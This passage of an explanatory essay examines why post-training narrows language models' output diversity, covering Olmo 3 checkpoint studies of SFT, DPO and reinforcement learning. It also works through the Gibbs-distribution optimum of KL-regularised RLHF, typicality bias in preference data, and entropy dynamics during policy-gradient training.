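Karouzos and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using Olmo 3's three branches. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion weights: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, maths, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and measured the average embedding distance between them, excluding any written reasoning.

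The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

SFT was the most damaging stage in both branches that used it, but Instruct's figure reflects two rounds of SFT. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62%, and finished 38% below the base model. The second round therefore made the answers more varied, recovering a median of 40% of what Think's SFT had removed.

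Karouzos and colleagues think the difference comes from the training data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including three generations of GPT models. A model that imitates two similar teachers learns a narrow range of answers. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) offer some independent support in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, where they found that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can lessen the collapse.

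The teachers also make it harder to rule out reinforcement learning as a cause. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 were trained with reinforcement learning, and the GPT models went through RLHF. Some of the narrowing that appears at SFT may have begun in the teachers' own training, just as text-davinci-002 may have copied earlier models.

DPO's effect depended heavily on how much variety remained when it began. On TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), a code-reasoning test and two sets of maths problems, Instruct's SFT checkpoint had lost only 8% to 10% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed another 42 to 63 points. On four tasks where the SFT checkpoint had already lost more than 60%, DPO removed between 2 and 13 points. This probably also explains why DPO did so little in the Think branch. If Think had reached DPO with its variety intact, the 4% in the table could have been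 much larger.

The two branches took different routes but finished only four points apart. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affect when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. Two branches are a small sample for a claim about a common final level, and these two share a base model, an SFT checkpoint and a reinforcement learning recipe.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity on average, but the effect varied across tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO had raised the Instruct branch's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37. In the Think branch, reinforcement learning raised diversity slightly on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that, without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning could bring back kinds of answer that SFT and DPO had suppressed, provided they earned a reward.

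RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless than it looks, because most of these models had not improved much. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their stories roughly tied with the base model's.

One of the six did learn a lot from longer training on code. About two-thirds of its programs passed the tests in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, a far higher share than the base model's. Its programs overall were slightly more varied than the base model's, but its correct programs were more alike, with an average distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model's.

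None of these 13 checkpoints went through RLHF in the strict sense, since Olmo 3 uses DPO and RLVR instead. *Beyond Surface Alignment* comes closest to a direct comparison, using another openly released set of checkpoints on a story-writing task. SFT again caused the largest drop in branching factor, to 2.35. Starting from the SFT model, DPO lowered it to 2.17 and PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, lowered it to 2.19. This suggests that the two preference methods narrow a model by similar amounts, though the evidence comes from one pipeline and one task.

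Karouzos and colleagues are right to say only that where in training the collapse occurs "co-varies" with the data. The SFT sets for Think and Instruct differ in their teachers, subject matter and whether they contain reasoning, and the two runs started from different weights. No run changed only one of these factors. The results also come from a single model family at one fairly small size, and the Olmo 2 results suggest that size can change which stage matters more. A cleaner test would train the same base model twice on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and ten in the other.

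Counting words instead of comparing meanings would have given almost the opposite result. On story prompts, the adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Think used a wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were more similar in meaning. Part of the rise in the n-gram score may be due to the base model repeating itself, which was also a problem in the replication of Janus's tests.

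### Reasoning and chat templates

Think's written reasoning might itself make its answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the model answer directly. On most tasks the answers were no more varied than before. The researchers conclude that the collapse in variety is in the weights and that switching off reasoning cannot reverse it.

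That conclusion is stronger than their own results on summaries support. The results shown here are for the finished Think model, and the win rates come from a language model that compared each summary with a reference summary.

| Source of the texts | Diversity, reasoning on | Diversity, reasoning off | Win rate, on | Win rate, off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38.2% | 12.5% |
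| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.091 | 0.220 | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| BBC articles | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Suppressing reasoning roughly doubled diversity in all three cases, and on Reddit posts brought it close to the base model's 0.353, so the claim that it never restores diversity is wrong. Quality fell sharply at the same time, so much of the recovered diversity may be of little use. The Think model was also never trained to answer without reasoning, so the test does not show how a model built for direct answers would behave.

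The prompt's layout may also narrow outputs. Instruct models receive messages inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Karouzos and colleagues report that Longfei Yun and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *The Price of Format*, that these templates cause diversity collapse. If so, comparing a base model given plain text with an instruct model given a template mixes the effects of training and the prompt, and the empty reasoning block does not separate them.

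Janus had similarly found that text-davinci-002 was most repetitive on questions and instructions, the formats it was probably trained on. When the prompt imitated a Python session, the model's random numbers were distributed fairly evenly, more so than davinci's. The distribution became less even when the same code was put inside a chat. A model can evidently retain some ability to vary its answers but fail to use it when the prompt looks like a conversation.

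### How much of the loss was error?

Some of the lost variety is wrong answers that training removed. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all 16 answers with that of the correct ones, on six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured the diversity of correct answers only on prompts with at least two. If the base model's correct answers were already alike, most of the measured drop came from removing mistakes, but if they became alike during training, it also removed good alternatives.

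In the Instruct branch, the amount of narrowing that remained among correct answers depended on the task. On HumanEval, the distance among all programs fell from 0.411 to 0.093, a drop of 0.318. Among correct programs it fell from 0.123 to 0.091, only about a tenth as much. On IFEval, which tests instructions such as keeping to a word limit, the distance fell by 0.195 among all answers and 0.178 among those that met the instructions, so nearly all of the narrowing also occurred among correct answers.

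According to the study's text, narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% on maths, under 10% on HumanEval and 38% on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. But the figures in the accompanying table work out to 62% on MBPP for the finished Instruct model and 65% for Think, so the 38% may be the share due to removed errors. Based on the table, removed errors account for most of the loss on only one of the six tasks, HumanEval.

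The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval comes partly from what counts as correct. If an IFEval prompt asks for an essay under 200 words, any essay that short passes whatever it argues, so training can remove many different correct answers. Fewer different answers are correct on HumanEval, because a Python function has to return particular values. The base model also had more errors for training to remove on HumanEval, where 18% of its programs were correct, compared with 45% of its IFEval answers.

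The calculation has a weakness on hard tasks because it counts a prompt only if the model answers it correctly at least twice. The base model's average therefore covers mostly easier problems, while the trained model's average also includes harder ones. If easy problems have fewer distinct solutions, the method understates how much variety training removed.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how many different usable answers someone gets from a fixed number of attempts. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that described only the input, and sampled 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and treated two valid programs as the same if they returned identical outputs.

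Preference optimisation can lower the share of valid programs that are distinct while increasing the number of distinct ones. Suppose an SFT model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, and 9 of them do different things. After preference optimisation, it writes 28 valid programs, 14 of which do different things. The distinct share has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the user has five more distinct programs to choose from.

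Shypula and colleagues found that, across models based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, those trained with preference optimisation scored higher on usable diversity than SFT models, which scored higher than base models. The advantage over SFT was clear for reinforcement learning but not statistically significant for DPO alone. Among only the valid programs, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates. Preference training therefore narrowed the valid programs, but it produced so many more of them that usable diversity still rose.

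The size of the lead depends on the scoring. The pairwise measure that Shypula and colleagues adopted counts a valid program and a broken one as different. Thirty-two identical working programs would score zero, but 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score about 0.52, although each set contains only one distinct working program. The bar for quality is also low, since a program can pass even if it returns something useless.

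For stories, the score was the quality of both texts (each rated from 0 to 1 by a language model) multiplied by how different the two were. Quality therefore counts twice. If both texts' quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while difference falls from 0.8 to 0.35, the score still rises from 0.20 to 0.22. Preference-trained models scored higher than SFT models on this measure but much lower on difference alone. A reader who wants one good story would prefer the preference-trained model, but an editor looking for twenty different plots might not.

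Karouzos and colleagues found the same conflict in stories. The finished Think and Instruct models each won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. But the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge saw only one story from each model at a time, so its choices could not take into account how similar the winning stories were to one another.

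The gain in quality also probably did not require all of the narrowing. The Instruct branch's SFT checkpoint already won 93% of its comparisons. Later training raised this to 97% and cut diversity by another quarter. But a score so close to 100% has little room to rise, so the test may have missed further improvements. Comparing the finished model directly with the SFT checkpoint would have been more informative.

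Summaries show more clearly what DPO added, because the judge compared them with fixed references. In the Instruct branch, DPO cut the diversity of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles by two-thirds and raised their win rate from 20% to 95%. For summaries of Reddit posts, it cut diversity by a quarter, and the win rate fell from 72% to 70%. The loss of diversity seems worthwhile for the news summaries but not for the Reddit ones.

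### Several views in one answer

A model can also repeat the same answer because that answer is more informative. A model that is 80% confident in a claim could reply "yes" eight times in ten and "no" twice, or it could reply "probably" every time. The second policy has no variety, but each reply tells the user that the model thinks the claim is likely but isn't certain.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) conclude that two changes largely explain the apparent drop in diversity after post-training. In their analysis of open-ended questions, post-training removed irrelevant and unhelpful content, and it produced longer answers, each covering information that the base model had spread over several. A conference poster by Lake and colleagues gives the example of an answer about Pluto that explains why astronomers no longer call it a planet, then mentions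 that many people still do.

The terms in their title come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if its answers match the spread of views in a population. It has Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the whole range of reasonable views. Sampling fifty answers to the same question and comparing them measures something close to distributional pluralism, but doesn't measure how many views each answer covers.

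An earlier workshop version of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports that prompting can produce the same shift as fine-tuning. The effect of prompt format therefore deserves serious attention, because if a suitable prompt makes a base model give longer and more uniform answers, outputs can narrow without fine-tuning.

However, current models don't cover the range of views very well. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 people, chosen to represent the US population, about the answers eight models gave to 60 questions. On a scale where 1 means an answer represents every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. A user who reads one answer will therefore usually miss most of the views that people hold. This doesn't refute Lake and colleagues, because a single answer from a base model might cover even less.

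The argument also works only when an answer can include several views. A request for one random number, one tree or one customer's name leaves no views to combine, and 7 is no more correct than 3. West and Potts found that models repeat themselves heavily on such prompts, as did Parikh. Neither fewer wrong answers nor longer answers can explain that repetition.

Lost answers to contested questions are harder to classify as right or wrong. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial topics, both finished Olmo 3 models kept only 22% of the base model's diversity, among the lowest figures for any task. Their answers also won more than 90% of comparisons with the base model's, so some of what disappeared was probably rambling or irrelevant. Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures can't show which perspectives were lost. The score could fall by the same amount whether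 a model dropped ten wordings of the majority opinion or the only statement of a minority one.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared the variety in models' outputs with the variety in the available training data, and found that narrower outputs had both good and bad effects. In programming, the models' code was more often efficient. For books that had divided readers, the models could produce only positive reviews. Each review might be well written and defensible, but someone who read a hundred of them would not learn that many readers disliked the book.

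## Why does the training objective favour a few answers?

When asked for a random number or the name of a tree, post-trained models still settle on 7 and oak, even though there are hardly any wrong answers for training to remove. This is partly because the objective that RLHF maximises has an exact best solution which, at the settings developers usually choose, can give nearly all of its probability to a few answers. A perfect reward model and unlimited training would not change this.

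### The best possible model

For a single prompt, the objective is E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Its solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers call this a Gibbs distribution, a name from physics.

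The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β · ln Z.

Putting this into the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel. What remains is an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β · ln Z is the same for every model π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match. The objective is therefore highest when π = π*.

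The ideal RLHF model matches a fixed target: the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. Because the reward is divided by a small β inside an exponent, modest differences in reward become large differences in probability. In the earlier fruit example, with β at 0.05, the probability of apple rises from 0.25 to about 0.7 if its reward is only 0.1 higher than that of the other fruits. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 0.1 means that about 52% of raters prefer apple to any one of the other fruits.

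### Small majorities

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the formula implies when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefers answer A to answer B, the reward gap is ln[p/(1−p)], and the optimal odds of A over B are

[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] · [p/(1−p)]^(1/β).

The table shows A's share of the probability when the reference model is indifferent between the two.

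| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | 99.97% | >99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | >99.9999% | >99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Raising odds to the power 1/β is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of β, so at β = 0.1 the model answers as if sampling from the raters' opinions at a temperature of 0.1. The table assumes rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Only the ratio r/β matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

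Setting β to 1 would reproduce the raters' split, but it would also leave many bad answers. Suppose nine in ten of the reference model's answers are rambling and score 3 points lower than the good ones. At that gap, 95% of raters prefer the good answer. The optimal model would still ramble 31% of the time with β at 1, but almost never with β at 0.1. However, a β low enough to remove the rambling also makes the model almost always choose one good answer over another that raters like only slightly less.

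Slocum and colleagues give an example from geometry. Raters prefer a synthetic proof 60% of the time and a proof with coordinates 40%, but a particular problem can only be solved with coordinates. A model that kept the 60–40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal model has an 84% chance of never trying them in those ten attempts.

Amplifying the majority isn't always a mistake. Slocum and colleagues point out that some disagreement is noise, because raters misread answers or click carelessly. If 60% of raters choose the correct answer and the rest choose wrongly by accident, a model that gives the correct answer 98% of the time is better than one that copies the raters' errors. The formula treats these errors and real differences in preference alike, since the reward gap is the same in each case.

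Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) disputes this kind of explanation, arguing that the pressure comes from maximising average reward and that the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second view. Without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the best model to give A every time. However, Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty does two jobs at once, because it splits into two parts:

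−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of ln π_ref(y) over the model's answers.

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Because β scales both parts, a developer can't increase the reward for variety without also tying the model more closely to the reference.

That second part can cause a different distortion when the reference model favours some answers over others, even if the reward model reproduces human preferences exactly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call its extreme form "preference collapse". They show that the optimum matches the raters' preferences when β is 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real language model does. Suppose β is 1 and 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference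 model makes B 99 times as likely as A. Then A gets only 1.5% of the probability, so the model nearly always gives the answer that most raters rejected. Lowering β to 0.1 raises A to 37%, but the same change would raise A to 98% if the reference model made both answers equally likely.

Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how unevenly reference models divide probability between them. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. This makes the result hard to apply to opinions. The probability of an opinion is the sum over all the texts that express it, and an opinion that takes many words to explain can have a huge number of individually unlikely phrasings.

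Removing the reference model altogether can also degrade a model's text. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a plain reward for entropy, OPT-1.3B's perplexity was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is per token. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B.

### Good answers with equal rewards

In mathematics and coding, developers often give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied what the optimum does with such ties. For any two answers,

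ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)]/β.

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears, and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model for any β. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 2% of the time, and is wrong the other 68%. When β is small enough to remove the errors, the common method rises to about 94% and the rare one to about 6%. The rare method is about three times as likely as before, but the common one is still 15 times as likely as the rare one.

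This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When correct answers have exactly equal rewards, the optimum preserves any imbalance between them in the reference model but doesn't narrow their range. This matters most when SFT has made some good answers rare before reinforcement learning begins.

When rewards differ slightly, β determines whether the more common answer or the better one ends up more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the better answer becomes the more likely one when β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. Both answers are about equally likely near that point, so lowering β can sometimes increase variety before reducing it. At much lower values, the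 better answer gets almost all the probability. For example, if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely.

These results led GX-Chen and colleagues to reject the common explanation that narrow outputs come from the direction of the KL divergence. The RLHF objective uses reverse KL, and swapping the two models gives forward KL. In the usual account, which Lambert gives, reverse KL penalises a model only where the model itself places probability, so the model can settle on one peak (or mode) of the target distribution and ignore the others. Forward KL, on this account, penalises the model for missing any peak, so the model spreads out.

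GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this behaviour appears when a model is too simple to match its target. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so it must either fit one or stretch across both. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks will reproduce the target at the optimum under either direction of the KL. They conclude that variety depends mainly on the shape of the target, not the direction of the KL, and that the rewards, the reference model and β determine that shape. The paper's ICLR 2026 version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, says more cautiously that the penalty shapes both the target and the divergence that training minimises.

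Using a forward KL penalty instead does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy can still take over if its reward lead is large enough relative to β. But its bound also shows that the direction of the penalty matters in practice. With two strategies, β at 0.01 and the better strategy starting at 10% probability, reaching 90% requires a reward lead of about 0.04 under reverse KL and 0.09 under forward KL. Reaching 99% requires about 0.07 under reverse KL but 0.9 under forward KL.

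*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) still defends the older explanation, arguing that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises a mode-seeking reverse KL. This is partly compatible with the argument of GX-Chen and colleagues about flexible models, which concerns the optimum that training would eventually reach. GX-Chen and colleagues agree that each training step follows the gradient of a reverse KL towards the target. If training stops early, the model may have concentrated on one peak without reaching the others.

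### A preference for familiar text

When rewards are equal, the reference model's habits carry over unchanged. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, argues that these habits get stronger if raters also like familiar text. It cites psychology findings that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. It calls the resulting preference for familiar text in the preference data "typicality bias".

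The paper models the reward as the answer's true quality plus α · ln π_ref(y), so α measures how strongly raters favour text that the reference model finds likely. In the optimum, exp(α · ln π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), and multiplying this by the existing π_ref(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

If α is zero, this is the earlier formula. If α is positive, both the penalty and the reward favour familiar answers.

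Suppose a reference model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three equally good one-word answers. The table uses α = 0.57, one of the paper's estimates.

| | Exponent | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference model, or no bias | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| Bias, β = 1 | 1.57 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 2.6 |
| Bias, β = 0.1 | 6.7 | 97% | 3% | 0.2% | 1.2 |

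The estimate comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers collected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating. They tested whether the answer to which a base model gave the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. It did, and α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. When the gap in typicality was one standard deviation, the more typical answer had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

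This is good evidence that raters favoured the more typical of two equally correct answers. It is weaker evidence that they did so because the answer was typical, since two correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and base models may assign clear writing a higher probability. A second test in the paper has the same problem. On four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, but this may be because better answers tend to be more probable. GPT-4 was the judge for one of those datasets, so the bias there isn't necessarily human.

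The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the regression that estimated α used the average per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer, but for a 100-token answer α has to be divided by 100, which lowers the exponent from 6.7 to about 1.06. Three equally good 100-token answers that started with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at about 51%, 30% and 19%. Typicality bias can therefore account for a large loss of variety in answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", but the estimate doesn't show that it sharpens the distribution of whole stories or essays to the same degree.

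Raters' bias towards typical text could still affect the style of long answers. At β = 0.1, training raises odds of 1.42 to the tenth power, which makes an answer 33 times as likely, so a moderate advantage in typicality per token has as much effect as a clear advantage in quality. More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the reward model would be learning a real preference.

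### How variety falls during training

The Gibbs formula gives the optimum of training but doesn't describe how training proceeds. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Since the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. Most of these settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. The others settled on 2, and the formula can't explain why the less likely of two equally rewarded answers would take over.

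Much of the narrowing happens because reinforcement learning strengthens common answers more than equally good rare ones. It makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the model's current average and less likely if it is below. The difference from the average is called the advantage. In the basic policy gradient method, an answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose correct answer A has a probability of 0.5, correct answer B has 0.1, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.4. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.6, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.4. But A's logit rises in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and B's in proportion to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A's lead grows only because the model tries it more often. A KL penalty would eventually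 restore the original 5-to-1 ratio, but its effect is weak when its weight, β, is small. Chance can also decide which answer wins, because the model learns from a limited sample, and a lucky run of one answer early in training can give it the lead.

The same calculation applies to tokens. Ganqu Cui and colleagues analysed it in a 2025 paper on entropy in reinforcement learning for reasoning models. They showed, according to Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, that entropy collapses mainly because of tokens that combine high probability with high advantage. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes the result for one step of plain policy gradient as

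change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov(ln π, π · A),

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the covariance is taken over the possible next tokens. Entropy falls when the tokens that the model already favours are also the ones that earn more than average, which is the usual situation during training. If a rare token does better than the common ones, entropy rises.

The formula in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) implies that raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above one divided by the effective number of options. In the fruit example, the effective number after training was 2.6, so the threshold is about 0.39. Rewarding apple, at 0.7, narrows the distribution further, while rewarding banana, at 0.1, widens it. Penalties have the opposite effect, so penalising a rare token narrows the distribution.

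These approximations fit real training runs well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 reinforcement learning runs and found that the covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them. The predicted size of the change was typically off by about 13%. The test excluded failed runs, so it doesn't show how well the formula works when training becomes unstable.

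The covariance formula does not make a fall in entropy inevitable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. Like PPO, GRPO uses clipping, which ignores further gains once an update has raised a token's probability by a set proportion, here 20%. A token at 60% can rise to 72% before reaching this limit, but one at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. When they raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy increased instead of collapsing. When they loosened the lower limit, which allowed rare tokens with negative advantages to fall further, entropy collapsed faster than in any other setting.

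Making more updates from each batch of answers also made entropy rise or fall faster, whichever it was already doing, and training on less varied problems generally lowered entropy further. The Gibbs formula has no terms for the clipping limit, the number of updates per batch or the variety of training problems, so it can't predict their effects.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a model must lose entropy to improve. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives, under restrictive assumptions, the approximate relation reward = b − a · exp(entropy). If this held generally, reward could rise only as the effective number of options fell, and it would reach its maximum of b − a when entropy reached zero. In one run, Jin and colleagues added a bonus that switched on whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy fell sharply at first,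 then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. At least for this model and task, performance could therefore improve without a lasting loss of entropy.

### How DPO treats rejected answers

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, so everything above about majorities and reference ratios applies to it too. This fits the earlier finding that DPO and PPO narrowed a story-writing model by nearly the same amount. But DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, and its loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer has risen relative to that of the rejected one since training began.

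If every comparison between two answers favours the same one, the loss never reaches a minimum and keeps falling as the model favours that answer more strongly. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so an answer that 40% of people would prefer can appear only as the rejected answer. The easiest way to reduce the loss may be to make the rejected answer extremely unlikely. With β at 0.1, the model has to increase the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of about 10^20 before its implied confidence in the preference reaches 99%. Developers stop training long before the loss gets close to zero, so the number of passes over the data limits the damage more than β does.

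The loss also doesn't specify which answers gain the probability that others lose. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start at 20%, and training reduces them to 10% and 0.1%. With β at 0.1, the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.49, although the preferred answer is only half as likely as before. The other answers have gone from 60% to about 90%, though nobody has judged their quality. In a real model, this can happen because the two answers share words and weights, so making one less likely can also make the other less likely.

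DPO makes rejected answers less likely, so its effect on variety depends on what those answers are like. If they are mostly errors, the model learns to make fewer errors. If they are mostly good answers that came second, the model learns to avoid reasonable alternatives, and a wider choice of rejected answers would suppress more of these alternatives.

### Reinforcement learning that kept most of its variety

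The theory should work best when a training run meets its assumptions, and one recent experiment nearly does. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. Each question had two possible answers, so in their RLHF runs they could calculate the average reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of estimating them from samples. The favoured side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker KL penalty, as the formula predicts. It also became dominant on topics not in the training data. The formula can't predict that, because it treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them.

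The predicted collapse may hardly appear in messier conditions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations, using a learned reward model and no special measures to preserve variety.

| Model | Training reward | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers | n-gram diversity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 10.94 | 0.220 | 4.01 | 0.413 |
| After GRPO | 14.80 | 0.193 | 3.96 | 0.497 |
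| After RLOO, a similar algorithm | 15.56 | 0.192 | 3.88 | 0.514 |

Reward rose by about 4 points, but embedding diversity fell by only an eighth. The number of distinct answers barely changed, and wording became more varied. This is surprising given the claim in the paper's title that such training is designed to collapse. Diversity may have fallen so little because Qwen3-1.7B had already been through post-training, which could have left it with less variety to lose than a base model.

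A more general reason is that real runs don't reach the optimum. The policy gradient shrinks as an answer becomes rare, because the model seldom samples it. With two answers, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them, so once one has fallen to 1%, the odds shift about 25 times more slowly than at an even split. A run of a few hundred steps won't get near odds of 10^43. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is mainly about the final optimum. When training stops early, the formula predicts which answers training favours, but not how much the outputs narrow.

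Some runs also lack the KL penalty that the formula assumes. Without it, every mixture of top-scoring answers earns the same maximum reward, so a model that always gives the same correct proof does as well as one that alternates among ten. The starting model and the details of training, such as clipping, then determine how much variety survives. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models were trained without the penalty and kept most of their variety, but most of them had learned too little to test the theory well.

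A stronger KL penalty reduced variety in Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment, which is harder to explain. The formula allows this over a limited range of β, because of the switch between common and better answers. But as β grows very large, the optimum has to return to the SFT model and its variety. Either their values of β were all within that limited range, or their runs stopped far from the optimum. We can't tell which from their diversity scores alone.

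The theory also doesn't cover SFT, which removed more variety than any other stage in Olmo 3's Think and Instruct branches. SFT has no reward to exponentiate, and its loss is lowest when the model reproduces the spread of answers in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT could either increase or reduce a model's diversity, bringing it closer to that of the data. If SFT narrows a model, the narrowed model becomes the reference model for preference optimisation, and an answer that SFT has made rare will stay rare unless it earns a higher reward than the common ones.

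## What stops working when outputs narrow?

A user who doesn't want a model's usual answer can ask for a different one. Prompting is the easiest way to adapt a model because it takes effect immediately and needs no training. Narrow default answers therefore do limited harm as long as the model still follows such requests.

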